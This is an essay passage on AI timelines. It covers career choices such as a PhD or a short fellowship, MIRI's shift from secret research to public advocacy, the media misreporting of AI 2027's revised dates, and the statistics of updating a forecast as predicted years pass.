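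Toby Ord, by contrast, includes a PhD among the slow projects that may remain a person's best option even if AI could arrive before they are finished. Narayanan believes this may be the best time in history to build skills, which also favours long training, though not necessarily at a university. One commenter reported often hearing aspiring safety researchers say they had chosen a PhD because they would have almost no influence if timelines were very short. The commenter thought they greatly underestimated what they could do in the short term, especially outside research.

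Levin's figures for a master's degree can be extended to this choice. On his rough estimates, 40% of the important decisions about AI fall within the six years of a doctorate that runs from January 2027 to the end of 2032. Those years account for 68% of the total once he gives the early years more leverage. The table shows how much more effective the doctorate would have to make its holder afterwards to match someone who went straight to work, assuming that the benefit lasts for the rest of the holder's career.

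| Value of the student's work during the doctorate | Needed afterwards, without leverage weights | Needed afterwards, with leverage weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 times as effective | 3.1 times |
| Half as much as a job | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| As much as a job | Any improvement | Any improvement |

What the student does before graduating matters more in this comparison than the date of AGI. A doctoral student with a good supervisor and a topic in AI safety may do nearly as much useful research as an employee, and if so, short timelines are a weak argument against the degree. For a student who must spend three years on courses and a supervisor's unrelated project, the degree is worthwhile only if it brings a very large benefit later. Two people who agree about timelines could therefore sensibly make opposite choices, depending on their offers.

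Whether to turn down a doctorate also depends on the alternative. Someone who has a research job in AI safety lined up gives up little, but someone who only hopes to get one may spend a year applying. In a discussion that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarised in May 2026, Todd described three timelines for AI that outperforms people at most tasks, from a couple of years to a few decades, and gave different career advice for each. He also described a way to move into work on AI risk within months, and stressed that many of the useful jobs aren't technical.

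### Short fellowships

Fellowships make this faster route practical. MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars) gives participants mentors and lets them try safety research for months instead of years. Most programmes on cleverhack's map say applicants need neither a PhD nor publications in machine learning. The map includes only programmes that are free or cover participants' costs, and that offer a defined cohort, a curriculum or mentors.

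A three-month fellowship takes about a twenty-fourth as long as a six-year doctorate. A student can do a fellowship first and apply for a PhD afterwards with a better idea of whether research suits them, so the two are less opposed than people debating them suggest. The fellowship also lets the field test potential researchers, and if a participant does badly, both they and the field find out within months.

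The route takes longer than the programmes themselves. cleverhack notes that the programmes usually accept applications only once or twice a year, for short periods, and that by October 2026 many had already closed applications for the coming winter. A student who misses a deadline might wait six months or a year for a three-month course and still have no permanent job at the end.

The placements that 80,000 Hours credits to its job board include contract work, scholarships, volunteer positions and fellowships such as MATS. A person who takes a fellowship and then a job could therefore be counted twice, and someone who takes one and then leaves the field would still count as a success.

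Even a high rate of later employment would not show that a fellowship had trained people well, because selective programmes admit applicants who already had a good chance of finding such work. A fairer test would compare the people a programme accepted with those it nearly accepted, by asking both groups what they were doing two and six years later. The later follow-up is needed because doctoral students would be only halfway through their degrees after two years, but the people who most want the answer expect human research careers to be over within six.

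### Which choices people can undo

A student who has started a PhD can usually leave if a much better opportunity appears, and some universities allow a temporary absence. A student who declined a place can apply again, but will lose at least a year and may not find the same supervisor or funding. Starting the degree and reviewing the decision every year therefore keeps more choices open for an undecided student with a good offer. This works only if the student does review it, since people find it hard to abandon a degree after several years of work.

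80,000 Hours could reverse parts of its strategy fairly easily. Its podcast could return to its old mix of subjects within a season, and new writers could update the old articles, which are still online. The career guide that Penguin Random House was due to publish in May 2026 is harder to change. It has two new chapters on AI, including one on why AI is the most pressing issue facing society, and the staff can't revise printed copies as they revised "AGI by 2030" on a web page.

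Trust and people are harder to recover. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined 80,000 Hours and supported the new strategy, acknowledged that it could be a mistake if it harmed the wider community, which she compared to eating the seed corn. A student who would have gone into pandemic prevention in 2025, but never came across the idea, will probably be settled in another career by 2030. A new director with a broader strategy could recruit students in 2030 but would have little hope of recruiting those missed in earlier years.

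Political campaigning can be the hardest choice to reverse, because opponents remember it. The university strategy warned that student activism could lead conservatives to see AI safety as a left-wing cause, which would make legislation harder to pass. It told groups to consider a protest only in a few circumstances, such as after a severe AI accident or as part of a national protest by a respected organisation, and to talk to the wider safety community first. Jurkovic's proposal, made less than two years later, would have many more people campaigning at once, with at most a year to succeed.

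## What short timelines changed in publishing, and the cost of naming a year

Researchers who believe time is short may publish less, so they can work faster, or publish more, so the world hears in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on AI safety since the early 2000s, has tried both.

### MIRI's turn to secrecy

In November 2018 MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety. The first reason its executive director, Nate Soares, gave in MIRI's *2018 Update* was that he expected staff to make progress faster if they didn't have to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders. He compared those ideas to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were of little use to most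 scientists until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. Researchers at closed retreats had also reported thinking more freely when they knew nobody would share what they said.

Soares also wanted to avoid helping anyone build more powerful AI. MIRI was looking for new theoretical foundations for AI, and he couldn't tell in advance what they might lead to. They might resemble interval arithmetic, a method of tracking rounding errors that doesn't make computers faster, in which case MIRI should publish them widely. Or they might resemble probability theory, which became central to machine learning.

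Of these two motives, haste matters most if AGI is close, while the worry about speeding up AI matters most if AGI is distant, because a new theory then has time to change how people build it. Soares made the second point himself. He added that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and that he wouldn't commit to a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. The 2018 policy is weak evidence that short timelines make researchers secretive, because MIRI had reasons to adopt it even if timelines were long.

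Soares expected substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and raise money. Donors, at least, kept giving for the next two years. For 2020, when most of its research was still private, MIRI reported gifts of about $6.4 million, against spending of a little over $7.4 million.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the research project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky lost hope partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Short timelines are a much clearer motive here than in 2018, because a slow research programme would be worth continuing if there were fifty years to finish it.

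Soares didn't know whether the problem was the theory, the difficulty of the subject or the way MIRI had done the work. Outside readers might have helped answer that, but the policy had largely excluded them. The policy may still have sped up the research, but nobody can tell from a single failed project.

### MIRI's turn to the public

In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI had reversed course before. Its founders set out in 2000 to build such AI as quickly as possible, then turned to safety around 2003, after Yudkowsky abandoned his belief that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral.

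Timelines were part of the reason for the change. In a poll in the autumn of 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median of 9 years until AGI and a mean of 14.6, which was raised by one answer of 52 years. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. But MIRI wrote that it "already had short timelines", so short timelines can't fully explain why it changed course when it did.

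The public's reaction to ChatGPT seems to explain more. Yudkowsky's article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was *Time*'s most-read page for a week. The US Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a Senate forum by asking the guests for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says the organisation had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to stop.

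One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought MIRI could contribute to the policy effort in the short term, but that its advantage over the medium and long term lay in research. She also expected influencing decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more in the next one to three years than regulation would.

MIRI's communications manager set out its new approach in the *2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024). People had advised MIRI to conserve its credibility and not risk it by sounding strange. MIRI chose instead to state its views bluntly, and accepted that in the short term some people might stop listening to it or inviting it. It planned a website, a book for general readers and a detailed online reference.

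MIRI treated urgency as a reason for silence in 2018 and for publicity in 2024 because its view of the obstacle had changed. In 2018 it thought it could solve the technical problem if its researchers were left to concentrate, but by 2024 it thought only governments could provide enough time.

### Fast posts and slow review

Researchers who do publish must decide how much checking to wait for. A forum post can appear the day its author finishes it, and a preprint (a paper released before other scientists have reviewed it) almost as quickly. Peer review often takes months and can take more than a year.

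Suppose a result is useful until transformative AI arrives, and a year of review raises the chance that it is correct from 70% to 85%. If a wrong result is merely worthless, then:

value of publishing now = 0.7 × years until AI arrives

value of waiting for review = 0.85 × (years until AI arrives − 1)

With three years left, publishing now is worth 2.1 and waiting is worth 1.7. With ten years left, publishing now is worth 7 and waiting is worth 7.65. The two options are equal at a little under six years, so people with timelines shorter than that have a reason to publish now.

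That reason no longer holds if a wrong result does as much harm as a correct one does good, for instance by convincing a company that an unsafe model is safe. Waiting is then better even with three years left, by 1.4 to 1.2. A researcher in a hurry should therefore be more willing to post a speculative idea than a reassuring test result.

Authors can also post a preprint and send the same paper to a journal, which removes most of the delay, but they still have to spend time revising and fitting their work to the format. Soares complained in 2018 that no AI venue wanted papers whose main result was that the authors were less confused than before. He thought his own papers did a poor job of explaining what he had been confused about.

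Good evidence on how often each route catches errors in AI safety research is hard to find. In one case, more than 100 people commented on the *AI 2027* scenario before it appeared, but outsiders still found mistakes in its timelines model within a few months. On AXRP, Eli Lifland credited Peter Johnson with pointing out problems before titotal's long critique. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

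This favours open publication, because strangers could test the model and its authors fixed it quickly. But the corrections came after many readers had stopped paying attention. The American vice-president, JD Vance, appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in an interview in May 2025, two months before Lifland changed his median. Formal reviewers might have found the mistakes before publication, though they would have had to examine the model as closely as titotal did. Review by volunteers is also unreliable. Johnson never wrote a long post about the problems, and Lifland was disappointed by how little high-quality work built on the scenario, given its many readers.

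### Why *AI 2027* kept its title

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, began the first draft with his colleagues in January 2024, when his median for AGI was 2027, the year in the title. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028. The AI Futures Project attributes the change mainly to an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had developed for its timelines model. Lifland's median was 2031.

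AI 2027 kept its date because Kokotajlo still thought 2027 was the most likely year and because changing it would have meant rewriting a near-final draft. Scott Alexander admitted in his Astral Codex Ten announcement, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", that the date "would be annoying to change".

One critic told Lifland that choosing the most likely year still felt disingenuous when both forecasters had later medians. The critic also expected the title to backfire, because once 2027 had passed, many people would decide that the authors had always been wrong and ignore the rest of the argument. A date between 2028 and 2030 would have kept the scenario relevant for longer.

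Lifland replied that a scenario can reasonably use any year between about the 15th and 85th percentiles of its authors' forecast, as long as they are open about it. By Alexander's estimate, the scenario falls at roughly the 20th percentile of arrival dates, inside Lifland's range but near its early end. Lifland also said the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. He conceded that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his own median and Kokotajlo's. He gave some weight to telling people that things could change very soon, but said the team had not explicitly considered which year would help the scenario spread most.

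Another commenter defended the choice by comparing it to planning a project. Someone might expect a job to take six months but, when asked to list the steps, produce a plan that takes four. The other two months allow for delays, some expected and some not. The four-month plan is easier to follow and criticise, even though the six-month estimate is more likely to be right.

The same thing happens in a scenario. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A scenario that follows the likeliest outcome every month never includes the event, but the chance of it happening at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 63%. If disruptions such as wars or strict new laws are more likely to slow AI than to speed it up, a scenario without them will usually show AI advancing too quickly.

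This is a good reason to write the story that way, but a weaker one for putting its date in the title, since many people see only the title. The team had foreseen part of the problem, and wrote two endings partly because they feared that a single ending would make them seem too confident. Lifland later said that the name had helped to focus readers on timelines more than the team had expected. When Kokotajlo appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Interesting Times*, host Ross Douthat told listeners that "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027.

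A later year in the title would also have been risky. A median year would still have had an even chance of passing before the forecast came true. *AI 2030* might by now look too late, since Lifland and colleagues now think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely to arrive during 2027, barring a substantial slowdown.

### The delayed doomsday

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model. On 6 January 2026, The Guardian's *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026) presented the update in its headline as a postponement of the end of the world. The article, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that Kokotajlo now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. It also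 mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines.

Other outlets were less careful. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a revised "doom timeline". It reported a delay of about three years but gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, which the original scenario had placed in 2027. Inc's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) said that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, AI kills almost everyone in only one of the two endings, and not until 2030.

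In their correction, the authors objected to articles that treated 2027 as a confident prediction or compared the old mode with a new median. They also pointed out that some articles had attributed Lifland's forecast to Kokotajlo, because the model's website showed dates based on Lifland's assumptions by default. The website had calculated those dates by setting every input to its middle value, so they weren't medians either. The median of many runs with varied inputs can be different.

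How far the forecast seemed to have slipped depended heavily on which figures a journalist compared:

| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the title against the reported date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | About 7 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
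| Kokotajlo's likeliest year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1–2 years |

The newspapers were right that the forecasters had moved their dates later. Kokotajlo had written in November that progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The authors accepted some blame because they hadn't published their old medians or new mode very prominently. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions by default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*.

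The correction didn't stop the error from spreading. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The 2034 figure was originally a model's date for superintelligence, but by then it had become Kokotajlo's median for AGI. It was also badly out of date, since during 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to an earlier date.

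### What a passed date costs

A warning that names an early year will probably seem to have failed, even when the forecast behind it is sound. If the authors give that year a 20% chance, they should expect it to pass without the event four times out of five. They can reply that they never claimed confidence, but people may remember only the title.

The damage could matter most if AI arrives soon after the missed date. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 implied a 72% chance that top-expert-level AI would not arrive before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. In about half of those cases, it would arrive during the next term. Safety advocates would then be asking a new administration to act quickly, just after the most famous date in their field had passed.

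People understandably distrust forecasts whose dates keep moving. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed to Elon Musk, who said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully autonomous driving was about a year away, and suspected other technology executives of doing the same with AI. Kokotajlo's record is different because he published probabilities and explained his revisions, but someone who reads only headlines may not know that.

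Staying silent can also do harm, because officials who hear about a 20% risk only once it has become a 60% risk may have no time to prepare. Suppose a dated warning does good if AI arrives by the named year and harms the forecasters' credibility if it doesn't. If the chance of arrival by that year is 20%, the good has to be more than four times as large as the harm for the warning to be worthwhile, while at 50% it only has to be larger. Preparation for a disaster could easily be worth four times as much as a few forecasters' reputations, but the harm may extend to other people who warn about AI and never chose the date.

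Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vance had read *AI 2027*, and Lifland said the attention it received was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thought many readers had rightly concluded that AI could advance quickly. How much naming a year contributed is hard to know, since Lifland also credited Alexander's rewriting for much of the success.

Specific dates can also build credibility, because they let readers check what a forecaster got right and wrong. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026, and OpenAI hired him a year later. Alexander judged that Kokotajlo had got nearly all of it right up to early 2025. Two of the mistakes Alexander listed were events that came earlier than predicted, namely American restrictions on selling chips to China and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy. The wave of AI-generated propaganda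 that Kokotajlo expected had not appeared.

Leaving out the year doesn't remove the risk to credibility either. MIRI's 2024 strategy update said that AGI might be only a few years away but named no year. A commenter worried about its claim that alignment is extremely hard, because the public might stop believing MIRI about anything else if researchers made progress in the next few years, or seemed to. Another commenter replied that MIRI should say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong. That standard is fair for dated warnings too, provided that people judge the forecaster's stated probability rather than the year in a headline.

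Forecasters can usually warn people about an early date without naming their project after it. The critic who disliked the title wanted a different year but did not want less warning.

### Ranges, percentiles and odds

Many of the warnings published in 2026 gave odds instead of a single year. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported an Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years. In November, Jurkovic published an open letter to his family. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reported that he put the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity by the end of 2030 at about even, unless people substantially slow its development. He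 also gave a 5–20% chance that people would be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027.

Jurkovic's wording is the most useful of these to someone making plans, because it includes dates, odds and the condition that would change them. It also protects him from being judged unfairly at the end of 2027, since he gives an 80–95% chance that people will be celebrating as usual. But a single uneventful year is weak evidence of whether odds like these were any good. Readers need a series of forecasts, or predictions about smaller events along the way, to judge the forecaster.

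The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. This time the year is a target. *AI 2040* proposes that governments and companies delay superintelligence until then so that the world has time to prepare. But anyone who sees only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could easily think the forecast had slipped by 13 years.

Uncertainty about dates is harder to express in ordinary conversation. One of Toby Ord's readers had been telling friends that AI might transform the world between 2030 and 2040, and felt this sounded hopelessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule it out before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Another reader proposed giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentile dates, much as American universities do for the test scores of admitted students. The first reader guessed that more than 90% of people would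 find three numbers more confusing than two.

Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 shows what each format reveals:

- Single likeliest year: 2028. This hides the fact that, on the same forecast, AI will probably reach the level of top experts later or never.
- 80% interval: 2027 to some time after 2050. This is honest about the uncertainty but gives no sign that much of the probability falls in the first few years.
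- Three percentiles: about 2028, 2030 and 2036. The gaps of two and six years show that the chance is concentrated early and has a long tail.
- Odds by a deadline: 28% before the next president takes office in January 2029, and 63% before the one after that, in January 2033.

Wide intervals become almost useless for more distant milestones. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. The odds of reaching a milestone by a given date are probably best for officials, who already plan around elections and budgets. Three percentiles give a fuller picture to readers comfortable with them. For everyone else, Ord's sentence conveys the main point without statistics.

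A reader of the correction recommended adopting intelligence analysts' practice of giving terms such as "likely" a fixed range of probability in every report. This would help with vague words, but the confusion in January was mostly about numbers. Forecasters can prevent such confusion more directly by publishing the same percentile, for the same person and milestone, at every update, with the previous figure beside it.

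## How a forecast should change when its date passes

If a forecaster publishes the same percentile at every update and learns only that AI hasn't arrived yet, each new date will still be later than the last. To decide whether the forecaster was wrong, a reader first needs to know how much of the change comes from ruling out dates that have passed.

### Deleting the years that have passed

When a year passes without the event, the forecaster deletes that year's probability and scales up the rest so that it adds to 100% again:

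new probability of a later year = old probability of that year ÷ (1 − probability deleted)

One of Kokotajlo's distributions for the arrival of AGI is a convenient example because it gives a figure for each year. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* quoted it in early 2025, next to another forecaster's estimate of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo had posted an earlier version in February 2024, in a discussion of the blog post *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024). The AI Futures Project quotes him explaining that he expected to need his money within three years, "because that's about when we get to 50% chance of AGI".

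| Year of arrival | Start of 2025 | Once 2025 has passed | If 2026 passes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 19% | – | – |
| 2026 | 19% | 23% | – |
| 2027 | 12% | 15% | 19% |
| 2028 | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| 2029 | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| 2030 | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| 2031–35 | 10% | 12% | 16% |
| Later or never | 24% | 30% | 39% |
| Median | End of 2027 | August 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| Wait until the median | 3 years | 3.6 years | 5.5 years |

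On these figures, two uneventful years would move the median by four and a half years, even if the forecaster never changed their mind. Kokotajlo's actual median in January 2026 was December 2030, more than a year later than the calculated date, so he must also have had other reasons for moving it.

The dates in the table are approximate. The student strategy's figures already account for 2024 being over, and applying the formula to the February 2024 version gives slightly different results, with 17.6% each for 2025 and 2026 instead of 19%, and a median of mid-2028 at the start of 2025.

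### Why the median can move faster than the calendar

Deleting 19 percentage points of probability from before the median moves the median later, past half that amount, or 9.5 points, so that the two sides are equal again. When 2025 passes, the median moves past the 6 points in 2028 and 3.5 of the points in 2029, which makes it about 19 months later. When 2026 passes, the median has to move past another 9.5 points, and it moves later by almost three years because the remaining probability is spread more thinly, with 4 points in 2030 and only 2 in each year after that.

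The speed depends on the hazard, which is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before:

speed of the median = hazard now ÷ hazard around the median date

In Kokotajlo's distribution, the hazard (the chance of arrival in a given year if it hasn't happened before then) is 19% in 2025 but 12–14% in 2028 and 2029, so the median moves about a year and a half later for each year that passes without arrival. Any forecast that combines a high chance of arrival soon with a long tail will behave this way. If the hazard rises over time, the median moves by less than a year. For example, if someone is sure that a building will be finished within ten years and thinks each year equally likely, the median moves six months later for each year that passes.

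### When the wait never gets shorter

If the hazard is constant, each year that passes without the event moves the median date one year later. At 20% a year, the median wait is 3.1 years today, and if nothing happens it will still be 3.1 years next year. A forecaster who has said "about three years" for several years running may therefore be consistent.

This defence gets weaker with each miss. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* brought up the example of Elon Musk's yearly forecasts of self-driving cars. If "about a year away" meant a 50% chance within a year, the chance of ten misses in a row was about 1 in 1,000. For someone who gave 20% a year, it would be about 11%, so ten misses would be unlucky but not strong evidence against the forecasts.

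A constant hazard also requires the forecaster to be certain of the rate, and nobody is certain of the rate for AGI. A more realistic forecaster might give equal weight to two hypotheses. On the fast one, existing methods are nearly sufficient and AGI has a 30% chance of arriving each year. On the slow one, something important is missing and the chance is 3%. Each uneventful year is more likely if the slow hypothesis is true, so weight shifts towards it:

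| Years without AGI | Weight on the fast hypothesis | Chance of AGI in the next year | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16.5% | 5.3 years |
| 1 | 42% | 14% | 7.2 years |
| 2 | 34% | 12% | 9.7 years |
| 3 | 27% | 10% | 12.5 years |

After three years, the median date is about ten years later than it was at the start. Both hypotheses have a constant hazard, so all of the extra delay comes from the forecaster learning which one is more likely.

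In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied similar reasoning to the whole history of AI. They modeled its arrival as a yearly toss of a coin with unknown bias. By then the field had gone 56 years without AI. If the chance each year were 10%, a wait that long would happen only 0.3% of the time, but if it were 1%, the wait would be unsurprising. The long wait was therefore strong evidence against high yearly rates, but it gave almost no help in distinguishing a wait of 200 years from one of two million. Their result depends on when the count starts and on the assumption that AI was as likely to arrive in 1956 as in 2012. That assumption is hard to defend because computing power has grown so much, so the model is more useful as a starting point than as a forecast.

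### How intuition goes wrong

People find this kind of updating surprisingly difficult. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked 61 American students about a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone opens the drawers one at a time and finds nothing. The probabilities then change as follows:

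| Empty drawers so far | Letter is somewhere in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

The searcher should become less hopeful that the item is in the desk, but more hopeful that it is in the next drawer. Across this problem and a similar one about waiting for a bus, only 12 of the 61 students got both directions right, and none got a full set of numbers right.

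In two thirds of their answers, the students held constant a probability that should have changed. Some insisted that the chance of the letter being in the desk stayed at 80% no matter how many drawers were empty. A few compared the search to a lottery, apparently because their statistics classes had warned them against thinking that past results affect the next draw. Others kept each drawer at 10%, so one empty drawer reduced the total to 70%.

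Both mistakes are easy to make with an AI forecast. Kokotajlo's distribution gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, including 19% for 2025. Once 2025 has passed without AGI, someone who still says 50% has ignored that fact, while someone who subtracts the 19 points and says 31% has forgotten to rescale. Only 81% of the original probability remains, so the correct forecast is 31 ÷ 81, or 38%.

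The two kinds of hope can also move in opposite directions in AI forecasts. If 2025 passes without AGI, the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 falls from 76% to 70%, but the chance of AGI in the next twelve months rises from 19% to 23%. A forecaster can therefore honestly publish a later median and be more worried about the coming year. The twelve-month chance falls back to 19% if 2026 also passes without AGI, and to 12% if 2027 does.

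Falk and colleagues also analysed a bus that arrives at random instead of on schedule, on a route that may have stopped running for the night. Both kinds of hope then fall the longer the passenger waits. A missed year should therefore make AGI next year seem more likely to a forecaster who thinks researchers are working through a limited list of obstacles, and less likely to one who thinks they are waiting for a breakthrough that could come at any time.

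Students did much better on the desk problem when the researchers added two locked drawers to represent the 20% chance that the letter was elsewhere. A third of a new group of 54 students answered correctly, though none of them managed to apply the method to the bus. A forecaster can do the same by picturing 100 drawers, with 19 labelled 2025, 19 labelled 2026, others labelled with later years up to 2035, and 24 locked ones labelled "after 2035 or never". As the years pass, the locked drawers make up a growing share of those still unopened.

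### What does reveal bias

Critics often treat a series of revisions in one direction as a sign of bias. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes a common complaint that people who keep raising a probability should notice the trend and move straight to the probability it is heading toward. The complaint is based on a real principle, that a rational person's current probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later.

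*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) explains that this principle restricts the average change but not the direction of the most likely change. At the start of 2025, Kokotajlo's distribution implied an 81% chance that his probability of AGI by the end of 2027 would fall to 38% within a year, and a 19% chance that AGI would arrive and raise it to 100%. The weighted average of these is 50%, where he started. He could therefore be unbiased and still have about a four in five chance of revising downwards.

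The rule about averages doesn't even hold for median dates. On the same distribution, the median had an 81% chance of moving about 19 months later and a 19% chance of being replaced by an actual arrival date in 2025, about two and a half years earlier. On average, it would move about nine or ten months later. Anyone testing a forecaster for predictable revisions should therefore use the probability of arrival by a fixed date, since medians tend to move later whenever the distribution has a long right tail.

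Carlsmith points out that, under this principle, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that one of their probabilities will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. He realised that he had broken this rule himself. He had published a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Together these implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI were built, but he expected to be much more frightened than that when he saw it. He could therefore tell, without any new evidence, that his 5% was too low by his own standards.

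Outsiders can't see what a forecaster privately expects, but they can check how much the forecaster's probabilities move. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. On a question that eventually gets an answer, a rational forecaster's movement should on average equal:

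starting probability × (1 − starting probability)

Kokotajlo's 50% forecast should move by a total of 0.25 on average, measured as the sum of squared changes and weighted by the probability of each path. If 2025, 2026 and 2027 all pass without AGI, his forecast falls from 50% to 38%, then 19%, then 0%, for a total of 0.09. If AGI arrives during 2027, the total is 0.70. A forecaster who swings from 30% to 60%, back to 30% and up to 60% again has already moved by 0.27 without learning the answer.

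Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their probabilities moved 20% more than they should have. The same people tended to move too much on different questions, so excess movement seems to be a stable personal trait. But the test needs a lot of data. By the paper's rule of thumb, it is reliable only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about twelve resolved questions that each started at even odds. A series of single best guesses, such as expected dates, is even weaker evidence of irrationality. The paper proves that a rational person could have produced any such series, unless there is some measure of how uncertain they were.

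A simpler test is to check whether many forecasts miss in the same direction. If a calibrated forecaster gives medians for ten unrelated questions, nine or more will fall on the same side of the truth only about 2% of the time. Ten people's dates for AGI are related because they all depend on one event, so if they all pass, that is closer to one miss than to ten. And until AGI arrives, people can score only the dates that were too early. Forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenue and other yearly results are much better suited to this test.

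Forecasters can miss consistently in the same direction without being irrational. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay cited the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, who studied financial markets where interest-rate forecasts seemed to shift in a predictable direction. People who are gradually learning about a slow-moving trend can produce this pattern while using the evidence reasonably. The forecasts were still wrong in the same direction, so anyone relying on them would want to correct for the error.

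Forecasters can check for overconfidence by counting how often their intervals contain the true value. If a forecaster gives 80% intervals for 20 separate questions, about 16 should contain it, and a calibrated forecaster would get 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time. The forecaster should widen the intervals if the misses fall both above and below them, or shift them if nearly all the misses fall on one side.

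### Why one miss says little

Suppose one forecaster gave AGI in 2025 a 19% chance and another gave it 2%, so they gave no AGI that year 81% and 98%. When the year passes without AGI, a neutral observer should shift the odds between them towards the second forecaster by a factor of only 98 ÷ 81, or about 1.2. Had AGI arrived, the odds would have shifted towards the first by a factor of 19 ÷ 2, or 9.5.

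People are likely to read too much into the uneventful year. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports evidence from an experiment and from betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If this holds for AI forecasts, a single missed year will damage a forecaster's reputation too much, and a long record of misses too little.

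A year also brings other evidence, which can easily outweigh the fact that AGI didn't arrive. In the example with two hypotheses, one year without AGI reduces the weight on the fast one from 50% to 42%. If AI also improved that year in a way that was twice as likely under the fast hypothesis as under the other, the weight rises to 59% instead. The median date is then about three months earlier than it was at the start of the year.

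Nikola Jurkovic's forecasts show both effects. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (December 2024), his median for AGI was three years away. By February 2026 it was the end of 2029, a delay of about two years. Deleting 2025 from a distribution like Kokotajlo's would explain most of that delay, but Jurkovic said he revised his forecast because his predictions for 2025 had been slightly too bullish and the progress had mattered less in the real world than he expected. Yet by November 2026 his median even for superintelligence was perhaps early 2028, barring a slowdown. Nine more months without AGI could only have pushed his date later, so what he learned about AI progress in those months must have had a much larger effect.

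## What the record of technology forecasts shows

AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet say whose date for it was most accurate. But many older forecasts about other technologies can now be checked, as can several years of forecasts about AI test scores and revenue. Studies of the older forecasts found large errors in both directions. The results from 2025 and 2026 are more one-sided, with AI improving faster than most forecasters expected, including some with short timelines. It still improved more slowly than *AI 2027* and some heads of AI companies had predicted.

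### Dates for human-level AI since 1950

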